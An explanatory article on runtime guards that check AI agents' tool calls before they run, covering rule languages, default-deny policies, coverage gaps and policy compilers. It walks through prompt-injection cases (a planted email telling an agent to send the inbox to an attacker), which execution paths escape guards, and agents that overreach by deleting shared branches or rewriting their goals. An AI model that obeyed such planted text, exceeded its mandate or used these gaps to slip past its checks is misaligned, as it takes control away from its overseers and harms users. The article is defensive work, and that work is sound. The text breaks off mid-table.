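# Checking an AI agent's actions before they run: rule-based and learned guards

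## What is a runtime guard, and which of an agent's actions does it see?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. Its tools can let it run a command, edit a file, send an email or move money. A runtime guard is a component outside the agent that examines each proposed action and determines whether it may run. Rule-based guards apply explicit conditions, so the same input always gives the same verdict. Learned guards use a trained model, often a second language model instructed to judge the agent's actions. Many products combine the two.

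### Between proposal and execution

Take an agent with access to a company's mailbox and bank account. A user asks it to pay the supplier invoice that arrived this morning. The model cannot open the mailbox itself. It can only write a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The run has three steps:

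1. The model proposes `read_inbox(today)`. The harness runs it and returns the text of the invoice email.
2. The model proposes `look_up_account("Halden Paper")`. The harness returns the account number on file.
3. The model proposes `send_money(account, 2400)`. The harness runs it, and the money leaves.

Anthropic describes the same cycle in the documentation for its agent-building kit: the model answers a prompt with text or tool calls, the kit runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model, and the cycle repeats. A trajectory is the ordered record of actions and results in one run.

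A guard acts after the model proposes an action and before the action runs. At step 3, the model has requested a payment but no money has moved, so if the guard refuses, there is nothing to undo. In Anthropic's kit, developers can attach their own code at this point.

A guard is a function *g*(*h*, *a*) = *v*, where *h* is the history so far, *a* is the proposed action, and *v* is the verdict. The verdict can be to allow the action, block it, ask a person, or change it. Anthropic's permission system offers all four, since custom code can allow, deny or modify a request, and the harness can ask the user about unresolved cases. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a guard that changes a call by having an access key removed from the arguments before the call goes out.

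A guard need not keep the whole history. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a runtime monitor with a state and two operations, one that decides on a request given the current state and one that updates the state after each step. In one such monitor, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use, and reading untrusted content removes some of them. In the payment run, this monitor could remove `send_money` as soon as the agent has read an email from outside the company.

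The simplest guards are stateless, meaning they check only the proposed action. With a limit of 5,000, a payment of 2,400 passes whatever happened before. A stateless guard cannot determine whether the account number came from the company's records at step 2 or from the email at step 1. Security researchers call the origin of a value its provenance, which in this example distinguishes a routine payment from a theft.

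A guard sometimes fails to return a verdict because its server is down or cannot parse the request. A fail-closed guard then blocks the action, while a fail-open guard lets it proceed, usually with an alert. This choice is easy to overlook. In Oathpost, the system Shaw built and tested, fail-open is the default even for roles whose policy the system otherwise enforces.

Unlike a runtime guard, training changes which actions a model tends to propose, but the model will sometimes depart from that tendency. Written instructions to the model have the same weakness. Microsoft points out that an instruction in the prompt sits in the same stream of text as retrieved documents and any text an attacker has put in them.

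Reviewing an action after it runs is too late to prevent harm. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a malicious tool that deleted a system file of group passwords. AgentSentinel, a defence that monitors events on the machine and kills any process it classifies as unsafe, correctly identified the deletion, but only after the file was gone.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that blocking actions at run time is the most mature way to enforce safety on agents. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

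### What a guard has to catch, and how it errs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old code branches, and it began deleting branches on the shared server. The agent may also make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may be redirected by prompt injection, which is when someone plants instructions in content the agent reads. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

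The defence in all four cases is to block the action, but the difficulty varies a good deal. An injected order to pay a stranger looks out of place beside the user's request, whereas an overeager action looks like sensible problem-solving taken one step too far, so a guard has to work out what the user authorised.

All four causes lie in what the agent chooses to do. Joos and Pradel add cases in which the agent chooses reasonably but still causes harm, because a tool doesn't behave as described or the code under test contains a hidden payload. A guard that evaluates only the agent's choices has no basis for blocking the action in those cases.

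Guards make two kinds of error, measured by the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that a guard flags or blocks, and the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 980 are harmless and 20 are harmful. If the guard blocks 49 of the harmless actions and lets 4 of the harmful ones through, its false-positive rate is 49/980, or 5%, and its miss rate is 4/20, or 20%. About three quarters of its 65 blocks stop harmless actions. This happens whenever harm is rare, so even a false-positive rate that sounds small can wear users out.

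Because the actions a guard should block are rare, its miss rate is also hard to measure. To test auto mode, the learned guard in its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary tool calls but only 52 real overeager actions, so each missed action changes the measured miss rate by almost two percentage points.

Test results also depend on what the tester counts. Joos and Pradel record a false positive when their guard refuses any part of a harmless tool call, and they separately count the calls that fail as a result. Many tools keep running after one refusal, so there can be fewer failed calls than false positives.

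Testers usually measure both rates by giving the guard a list of proposed actions and scoring its answers. This measures how well the guard judges those actions, but not how many of an agent's real actions would reach the guard.

### Complete mediation, and how far guards achieve it

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the early 1970s, on machines that many users shared. They proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A guard that relies on a large language model fails the last condition because the model is too large to analyse and test in this way. The requirement to check every access became known as complete mediation, and whether a guard meets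 it for an agent has to be determined by testing.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured which of an agent's actions a guard sees. They first listed the paths from a model's decision to an effect in the world, and found 15. These include a call to a remote tool server, a function inside the harness, a program the harness starts, a direct network connection and work the agent delegates to a sub-agent. They traced the paths in real harnesses, with two AI models proposing and reviewing candidates, so the list may be incomplete.

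They then identified eight arrangements for the check, ranging from no guard to enforcement in the operating system's kernel, the core program that all other programs use to reach files and the network. For each pair of path and arrangement, they worked out on paper whether the action would reach the check.

To test the analysis, they replayed a fixed script of 15 actions through a real harness. No language model was involved, so every run performed the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared that record with the guard's own log. An action counted as checked if the guard evaluated it, as bypassed if it took effect without evaluation, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it. Before each run, the guard had to refuse one forbidden action to show it was working.

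All eight arrangements used Pi as the harness, and a second harness, OpenClaw, provided a cross-check on the plain gateway. The guards were two gateways (one from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway), Pi's permission step and policy engine, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel.

| Where the check sits | What it can read | Paths checked on paper (of 15) | Result with 15 actions |
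|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | Nothing | 0 | None checked |
| Gateway in front of web-based tool servers | Full content of each request | 1 | Only tool calls over the web protocol HTTP |
| Same gateway, with other outbound traffic shut off | Same | 1, and 1 more prevented | Same, and 2 network actions prevented |
| Same again, with local tool servers routed through it | Same | 3, and 1 more prevented | All 7 tool calls |
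| Harness's own permission step | Tool name, arguments, session | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Permission step plus gateway | Both of the above | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Argument values | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses, process history | 13 | 7 actions, none of them tool calls |

Guards below the kernel fall well short of complete mediation. Five of the 15 paths pass through no check at that level, so adding a gateway to a harness's permission step gives the guard more information but doesn't let it cover any more paths. In the run with both installed, 8 of the 15 actions took effect without any policy evaluation.

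In principle, a guard in the kernel covers 13 paths, including all four that the script exercised, so it should check all 15 actions. ActPlane checked only 7. It missed every tool call and one network action that falls into a gap its developers document. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the particular points in the kernel where ActPlane attaches, not to the kernel position itself. That analysis is fair, but anyone who deploys ActPlane still gets the lower coverage.

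The two kinds of guard miss different actions. The harness-level checks covered the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions. Together they would cover 14 of the 15 actions, though guardscope has no run with both in place.

These figures come from a small test in which the script exercised 4 of the 15 paths, so the rest of the analysis is untested. Coverage also doesn't measure protection, since a guard that checked every action and allowed them all would get a perfect score. The finding is still relevant to what companies install. When Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products by position, gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they could find to test.

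### Meaning at the gateway, coverage in the kernel

No single position does everything, as the payment example shows. At a gateway, the guard receives the name `send_money`, the account and the amount in readable form, so a payment limit takes one line to write. In the kernel, the same payment appears as a process opening an encrypted connection to some address. Joos and Pradel note that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker look identical at that level. The kernel's record also includes processes unrelated to the agent.

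Readable requests also have a weakness, because they describe only what a tool is supposed to do. In Joos and Pradel's test, the malicious tool was described as validating a software patch. It did so, but it also deleted the password file. Neither the call nor its output showed anything wrong, and AgentSpec, a rule-based guard, allowed the call. A guard built on Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, prevented the harm only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, which stopped the agent before it reached the malicious tool.

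The same difficulty arises in ordinary work, without any attacker. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project that requires tests before every commit, the step that records a change to the code. If a script that the agent wrote earlier makes the commit, a guard on tool calls detects only that a script ran.

To find out what guards would have to observe, the ActPlane paper extracts 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects write for coding agents. About 45% depend on events that an operating system can observe, such as a command or a sequence of commands. Another 38% require reading the contents of files, which ActPlane does not do, and 17% concern reasoning or style and leave no trace in the system. Even a kernel guard that observed every operating system event could therefore enforce fewer than half of these policies.

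*Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent so that all input and output must pass through one boundary, and puts the monitor there. Coverage then no longer depends on which interface the agent uses, whereas a monitor on tool calls handles only the actions an agent declares. The drawback, again, is that it is harder to tell what an action means. Whether an effect is authorised often depends on provenance, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A guard that can only allow or block must then err by refusing legitimate work or by letting attacks through.

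AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, before the kernel carries them out. It passes each one to a language model together with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for making it. The model judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. AgentBouncer always blocks access that the model judges unsafe, and the less the task needs the access, the more confident the model must be that it is safe. For example, editing the file that configures a user's command line is acceptable if the task is to change that configuration, but suspicious if the task is to update a project's documentation. AgentBouncer also forces network connections through a proxy that decrypts them, because the kernel handles only their encrypted content.

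Even a simple command produces far too many system calls for a language model to judge one by one. AgentBouncer therefore allows routine calls from a list of 60 prewritten permissions and reuses the model's earlier verdicts for the rest of the run. Reusing verdicts is suspect under the classical doctrine of complete mediation, because permission can change after the check. Joos and Pradel assume that, with a fixed task, a verdict stays valid until the run ends.

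Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks on a coding agent; 338 succeeded with no guard and 36 with AgentBouncer. One rival defence stopped about as many, but the agent's success rate on its proper tasks was 72 percentage points lower with it. Joos and Pradel assembled the attacks themselves and tested only one agent design. Still, the large drop in successful attacks suggests that existing guards fail largely because they don't see enough of what the agent does, and not only because they misjudge what they see.

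### One policy at several points

A company that wants both content and coverage will end up with guards in several places and expect a policy to mean the same thing in all of them. Shaw tested that expectation on Oathpost, which can intercept an action inside the agent's process, at a gateway to a tool server, on the network path, or in a hook that a coding agent triggers before each tool call. All four query the same decision service. Guardscope examines whether a check lies on an action's path, while Shaw assumes it does and tests whether the checks agree.

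Across 1,865 comparisons, the decision, the reasons and the audit record matched those of the in-process check in all but a handful of calls, which had an argument that the hook could not convert into a message. The hook never sent these calls to the decision service, so the policy and the service, though both correct, had no effect on them, and the fail-open setting allowed them to proceed. Shaw found the fault only by generating 1,360 extra test cases, after the hand-written ones had missed it.

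Agreement also requires that the guard receive the facts a rule needs. At the network position, the guard lacked those facts in 367 of 1,540 test cases. The gateway and the hook each lacked them in over a thousand, but most of those cases resulted from how Shaw's test software was set up. Excluding them leaves about 320 for each. The in-process check receives every argument but not the network destination. Shaw built both the system and the test, and other products may behave differently.

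Microsoft's proposed Agent Control Specification, an open standard with a reference implementation, defines eight points at which a harness consults a guard: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when the agent sends its final answer, and when it shuts down. The guard can allow, warn, deny or escalate, and it can also have sensitive content redacted. If the policy or the evidence fails to load, the specification prescribes fail-closed handling.

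In Microsoft's example, an email agent is not allowed to email anyone outside the company. The developer writes this policy once and sets it to be checked before each tool call. Two programs written in different languages load the same policy file and block the same message. This would save work for a security team that now has to rewrite its rules for every agent framework it uses.

The standard specifies when the harness requests a verdict, but the harness still supplies the context, *h* in the notation above, which may be very little. Each request is evaluated separately, so earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of documents the agent has read and any approvals count only if the harness includes them in the snapshot it sends. The specification also connects to agents at the points that existing frameworks expose, and a check on tool calls inside the harness covered 5 of guardscope's 15 paths.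 The verdict comes from the policy the developer attaches, which in the email example is a short rule in Rego, a language for writing access policies.

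## How does a written rule decide whether an action may run?

Microsoft's email rule tests only the recipient's address. A coding agent, a household robot or a self-driving car can do harm in many more ways, so rules for them must be able to express more conditions. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a small language for writing such rules and tried it in all three settings. They presented the work in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference.

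### The parts of a rule

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that makes the guard evaluate the rule. The check is a list of conditions that together describe the unwanted case. If all of them hold, the guard carries out the enforcement; otherwise the rule has no effect.

The language has three general triggers: the agent is about to act, its surroundings have changed, or it has finished its task. Developers add triggers for their own field, such as a call to the Python interpreter, a robot's pouring motion or a red light ahead of a car.

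Each condition is a predicate, a function that returns true or false. AgentSpec provides the grammar, and developers write the predicates, which might test whether a shell command is destructive, whether the object a robot is about to throw is fragile, or whether an obstacle is within a given distance. A predicate can read the user's request, the run so far, and the proposed action, so AgentSpec rules don't have to be stateless.

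Four enforcements are available:

- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` pauses the agent and lets the user decide.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action the developer chose in advance, such as slowing a car down.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the agent's own model that it has broken a rule and has it plan a different action.

With self-examination, rules lose some of the predictability that makes them attractive. A rule still triggers in the same cases, but a language model's output determines what happens next.

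Wang and colleagues illustrate the language with a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but a new colleague could have the same name. The rule is five lines long:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the agent proposes two transfers, the first to the son and the second to a stranger.

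1. The first transfer sets off the trigger. The guard runs `is_to_family_member`, which returns true, so the negated condition is false. The rule has no effect and the money goes out.
2. The second transfer sets off the same trigger. This time the function returns false and the negated condition is true. The guard pauses the agent and shows the user the transfer. If the user agrees, the payment runs, and otherwise the agent stops without paying.

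The rule is easy to read because the hard part is inside `is_to_family_member`. Two companies could install the same five lines and get very different protection, depending on how that function works. A stranger called Bob would pass as the son if it compared first names, but not if it looked up the account number in a list the user has verified.

### Three tests of hand-written rules

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on two published benchmarks and a set of driving scenarios, using rules they wrote by hand from descriptions of the risks.

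| Setting | Cases | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (RedCode-Exec) | 750 risky instructions in 25 categories | 25 | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run |
| Household robot (SafeAgentBench) | 250 hazardous tasks in 10 categories, plus safe tasks | 12 | Hazardous tasks completed fell to 0% in every category; safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Driving (Apollo) | 8 scenarios | 6 | All runs complied with the traffic rules |

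The coding test comes from *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *RedCode* covers 25 kinds of risky operation, 12 from earlier agent benchmarks and 13 from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, with 30 Python programs for each. Translations into shell scripts and plain English bring the total to 4,050 prompts. The agent works in an isolated container, and a script then checks whether the harm occurred, for instance whether a password file is still there.

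In the AgentSpec test, the agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 79% of those programs. The paper's headline figure is over 90%. The difference comes from 58 programs in two categories, a missing default case and a duplicate key, that the agent wrote without the bug the instruction described. Without those programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%.

Wang and colleagues then read the flagged programs, acting as the user, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run. These were all the programs the rules had flagged in four categories. One category was unsafe deserialization, where a program turns stored data back into live objects, which can run hidden code. The rule flagged 24 programs for this, but the data was a fixed, harmless value written into the program itself.

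The rules did worst on side-channel flaws, flagging 3 of 25. These flaws leak a secret indirectly, for example through the time a comparison takes. A program can have such a flaw without containing any suspicious command, so a rule has little to match.

RedCode-Exec contains only risky instructions, so this test doesn't measure how often these 25 rules would wrongly interrupt ordinary programming (their false-positive rate).

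The household test, *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones in simulated rooms, where a robot has 17 actions such as picking up, pouring and switching on. The hazards range from fire and electric shock to broken ornaments. Without AgentSpec, the agent completed 79% of the breakage tasks and 69% of the property-damage tasks. It completed none of the liquid-spill tasks even with no guard, so the zero in that category doesn't show whether the rules work.

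One AgentSpec rule about pouring covers 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. Told to fill a mug and pour it onto a laptop, the agent plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. AgentSpec allows the first four steps. Before the agent pours, AgentSpec checks the target against a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the agent because a laptop isn't on the list.

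Yin and colleagues had tried a learned alternative on the same benchmark, with GPT-4 inspecting each planned step and halting the robot if it judged the step unsafe. This did not significantly improve safety without also impairing the robot's planning. AgentSpec lost about four percentage points on safe tasks, which compares well, although the two teams used different agents and measures. AgentSpec's rules also had an advantage because the people who wrote them already knew the hazard categories.

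The driving result is the least informative of the three, because Wang and colleagues took the rules from FixDrive, earlier work on repairing violations in these same scenarios, and expressed them in AgentSpec. One rule sets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking when the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. Full compliance in eight scenarios shows that AgentSpec can express such rules and that Apollo, Baidu's driving software, can apply them, but it is little evidence about roads the rules weren't written for.

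The paper does not name the language models behind the coding agent and the robot. It dates from early 2025, so the models are at least that old, and the benchmarks come from the GPT-4 era. A rule-based guard gives the same verdict on an action whichever model proposes it, but a newer model will refuse different instructions and write different programs, so the rules could catch a larger or smaller share of the harm.

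### Speed, repeatability and a record

Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. These delays are short enough for a guard to check every action. Enforcement can take far longer, because self-examination requires another call to a language model and an inspection lasts until the user answers.

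Testing is also more useful for rules than for learned guards, because a rule that blocks a certain payment in testing will block the same payment in use, provided its predicates get the same facts. When a rule blocks an action, the log can record the rule's name and the conditions that held, and an auditor can rerun the check. This works best when the rules are kept in a separate file. Microsoft points out that checks written into an application's code can give firm guarantees but are hard to audit or reuse.

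Repeatability helps attackers too. A command that slips past a rule once will slip past it every time until somebody changes the rule.

### Predicates have to be computed

Someone has to define "destructive" in terms a program can check. Wang and colleagues suggest a function that searches the agent's code for a command such as `rm`, which deletes files on Linux and similar systems.

Such a text pattern misses some deletions and flags some harmless ones. It catches `os.system("rm report.txt")` but not `os.remove("report.txt")`, which deletes the same file through Python's own library. It also misses a program that opens the file and erases its contents. Yet it flags an agent that uses `rm` to delete a temporary file it made a minute earlier. Developers should add more patterns, but each one only describes a way to write a deletion, and the text of a command doesn't show whether the user wanted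 the file deleted.

A rule that combines predicates can still fire on the wrong programs. One RedCode rule, meant to catch programs that spread content from untrusted websites, fires if a program requests an address outside an approved list and also writes some output. A program that fetches an unlisted page and prints only the word "done" meets both conditions without spreading any of the page's content. To exclude such programs, the guard would have to trace whether the fetched text reaches the output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check sufficient as a first safeguard.

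Some harms leave almost nothing for a rule to match. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through AgentSpec with three compact rules, covering file deletion, data sent out by web request and access to system files. In some of those runs, the agent drifted from its assigned role or rewrote its own goal, and none of the three rules describes failures like these. The call to Joos and Pradel's malicious patch validator also contained nothing for a rule to match.

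A developer can also use a model to evaluate a difficult predicate. In Microsoft's specification, classifiers and LLM judges (language models prompted to give a verdict) can add their findings to the facts that a rule uses. For example, a rule might be "block if the classifier marks this message as confidential". Applying the rule is still predictable, but the guard as a whole is only as reliable as the classifier.

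### Progent's lists of permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses policies that describe which calls an agent may make, and the guard blocks the rest. AgentSpec rules instead describe situations in which the guard should intervene.

Each Progent rule names one tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the calls that match. A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. The conditions can compare numbers, check membership of a list, measure a list's length or match text against a pattern. When a call arrives, Progent goes through four steps:

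1. It picks out the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the forbid rules first and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tries the allow rules and lets the call run if one matches.
4. If nothing has matched, it blocks the call.

When a guard blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user to decide, or return an error message to the agent. Progent normally returns an error message with the reason for the block and a suggestion to continue the task another way.

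Progent's conditions apply only to tool calls and are much more limited than AgentSpec's predicates, which can be any Python function. These limits let a program compare two policies exactly. A change to a policy is a narrowing if the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, and an expansion otherwise. For each tool, a solver (a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true) searches for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would reject. If no tool has such arguments, the change is a narrowing.

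Shi and colleagues use this comparison to let a policy change during a run. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions, but changes that expand them need approval from a person or from a setting chosen beforehand. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has influenced the proposed change, though a careless approver can still grant too many permissions.

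Progent was tested with gpt-4o, a model from 2024, on two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as they did without Progent. These tests used the worst case for security, in which every expansion of the policy was approved. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

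A language model wrote most of these policies, so the figures reflect how well it wrote them as well as how well Progent enforced them. Most failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written policies that drew on knowledge of which tools to trust reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero.

### What happens when no rule applies

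AgentSpec allows an action that no rule covers (default-allow), while Progent blocks it (default-deny). These defaults apply when the guard is working properly but finds no matching rule, whereas failing open or failing closed describes what happens when the guard itself fails.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows the difference. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account, `alice`. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to `eve@evil.com`, and the agent obeys it.

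Suppose one guard is default-allow, with rules against deleting files and making large payments. The other is default-deny and allows only four actions: searching for the to-do email, reading the 20 most recent emails, looking up the Slack handle, and sending Slack messages to `alice`.

| Proposed call | Default-allow guard | Default-deny guard |
|---|---|---|
| Post the summary to `alice` on Slack | Runs | Runs |
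| Email the inbox to `eve@evil.com` | Runs, as no rule mentions email | Blocked, as no rule permits email |
| Email the summary to a colleague, if the to-do list had asked for that too | Runs | Blocked until someone adds a rule |

The default-deny guard stops the theft even though nobody thought of email as a way to get data out, which the default-allow guard's author would have needed to do. The last row shows the drawback of default-deny, which is that it also blocks useful actions its author forgot to allow. These false positives are easier to discover than the misses that occur when the author of a default-allow guard forgets a dangerous action, since users complain about blocked work but may not notice a theft. That is a good reason to prefer default-deny for agents that can send money or private data.

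Default-deny takes more work, because the right list of permissions depends on the task. An agent needs `send_email` to answer email but not to summarise it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews an earlier version of Progent, warns that writing Progent's policies by hand remains error-prone. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write them by hand for every step of every possible request, so they use a language model.

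The two defaults can also be mixed. AgentSpec's pouring rule is default-deny for one kind of action. It stops the robot from pouring onto anything not on its list, while actions that no rule mentions still run. A company might use default-deny for payments and outgoing email and default-allow for reading and searching.

Default-deny protects more when the tools are narrow. Permission to send Slack messages to one person is narrow, but a single permitted Python call can contain any program, so the guard must go back to searching code for patterns. An attacker can also stay within a narrow permission. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, the agent must be free to choose one, and a seller's planted text can steer it towards the seller's own model. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop such attacks, because the task requires the purchase call.

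## Where do the rules come from, and who checks them?

A language model wrote most of Progent's policies, and AgentSpec's rules were written by people who knew which hazards the tests contained. A company usually starts from a policy document meant for its employees. The specification problem is how to translate that document into conditions that a program can test. At run time the guard checks actions only against the finished rules, so if the translation changed the policy's meaning, the guard will consistently enforce the wrong policy.

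Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. On one benchmark they cite, language models translated plain-language descriptions into PDDL, a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Translations like these usually have valid syntax, so a parser accepts the wrong ones too. One benchmark is weak evidence, and this one tests planning problems rather than company policies, but models make similar errors when they translate policies.

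### One sentence from an airline's policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for a guard on tool calls. They tested it on the policy of a simulated airline's customer-service agent, which contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Turning that sentence into a rule takes four choices:

1. **The type of rule.** The sentence prohibits something, so the compiler produces a rule that blocks a call while its condition holds.
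2. **The condition.** The closest match is `cabin_is_basic_economy`, which tests the cabin class of a reservation.
3. **The tool.** The compiler attaches the rule to `update_reservation_flights`.
4. **The facts.** The condition needs a reservation number, which the tool takes as an argument.

The rule is wrong because the tool it blocks, `update_reservation_flights`, can change the cabin as well as the flights. Another clause of the policy lets basic-economy customers change cabin if they keep their flights, so the guard refuses an upgrade that the airline allows. Yu and colleagues examined 15 refusals by this rule, and in all of them the agent was trying to change only the cabin. At least four refusals were plainly wrong. In the other 11, a language model reviewing the calls found different reasons to block them, such as the payment method, which this rule doesn't check.

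Yu and colleagues also had a set of hand-written reference rules, and it contains the same mistake, with one rule attaching the same condition to the same tool. When they compared the two sets on recorded runs, the reference rules refused all 228 of the airline calls that the compiled rules refused. The compiled rules therefore have perfect precision when measured against the reference rules, but this comparison can't reveal an error that both sets contain.

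A rule translated from a written policy can also be too weak. In a policy for a travel agent, one clause allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. One user had asked for an email, which counted as a change, so the guard let the agent create an event that an attacker had planted.

### Guards whose rules a model writes

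In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the guard's code while the agent was working. The operator supplies the rules in prose, such as which hospital staff may read which databases. For each request, the model plans a check and writes a short program to carry it out, which the guard runs to get a verdict. With GPT-4 as the model, GuardAgent was right on 98.7% of 316 hospital questions and 90.0% of 200 web tasks. When GPT-4 judged the same cases without writing code, it was right on 97.5% and 82.5%.

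One hospital case shows why code can help. Answering a nurse's question required the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses may not read diagnoses. The model that judged without code added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permissions and granted access, whereas GuardAgent's program compared the databases required with those permitted and denied access. Code doesn't help when the model overlooks a rule, and GuardAgent with GPT-4 missed 20% of the violations in the web tasks. Nobody can review the programs in advance, because the model writes a new one for each request.

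*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) translates policies into rules before deployment. GPT-4o extracts policies from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, writes them as logical rules, then splits vague rules into testable ones and merges duplicates. Experts can correct the result. Some rules may still be wrong, so training gives each one a weight, and breaking a rule counts against an action without automatically blocking it.

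ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had violated, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. A model still has to determine at run time whether each condition holds, which took about ten GPT-4o calls and half a minute per case. The test also provides little evidence that the translation was accurate, because Chen and colleagues built the harmful cases by attacking an agent until it violated one of the policies they had extracted. A clause lost in extraction wouldn't appear in the test.

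Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules and the Python functions that evaluate them. For the coding and household tests, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some misses came from copying the examples too closely. For instance, one rule protected only the system files named in the examples. For driving, o1 had no example cases, and its rules prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios. In one of the other three, the rule failed because it limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane.

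For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of flagged cases that are truly risky, and recall the share of risky cases that the rules flag. By those definitions, nearly every alarm would be justified, so people would come to trust the guard, but about 29% of risky tasks would go ahead without an alarm. However, the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which would put the miss rate near 4%. The paper doesn't make clear which description is right.

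One rule meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove didn't classify a kettle full of wine as dangerous. Another, meant to prevent harmful pouring, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Wang and colleagues blame the second kind of error on vague requirements and recommend more precise ones, which returns much of the work to people.

### What NOMOS checks before using a rule

The NOMOS compiler treats a model's rules as unreliable until ordinary code has checked them. It works in four passes:

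1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. A program checks the candidates against the descriptions of the agent's tools, repairs or drops defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

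People write the list of conditions in advance, with code to evaluate each one. They also record which arguments a condition reads and which tools can change its result. The list has 34 conditions across the airline, retail and telecom policies.

For the airline, the model produced 79 candidate rules, of which 29 had structural defects. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 rules remained. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first, which the model turned into a defective rule that blocked every tool until authentication. Two of those tools perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule. The checker removed the two tools from the rule's scope. In a separate trial without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

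These static checks, made without running the agent, confirm that a rule's tools exist and accept the arguments the rule reads, and that the rule doesn't block the tool that would satisfy it. They don't confirm that the rule matches the policy's meaning. They also examine rules one at a time, so two rules can pass and still block each other. Nor can they detect a policy clause for which the model wrote no rule. The airline candidates came from only six of the policy's eight sections.

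One telecom rule passed every static check even though it reversed the policy's meaning. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the rule blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over runs recorded without a guard. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. NOMOS flags a rule for repair if it would refuse at least 90% of the calls to a tool in these successful runs. No airline rule reached that threshold, so the basic-economy rule stayed in place.

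### The airline results

The airline test comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A small open model with 26 billion parameters attempted each of 50 tasks five times.

| Airline test, 250 runs | No guard | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent made | 353 | 116 |
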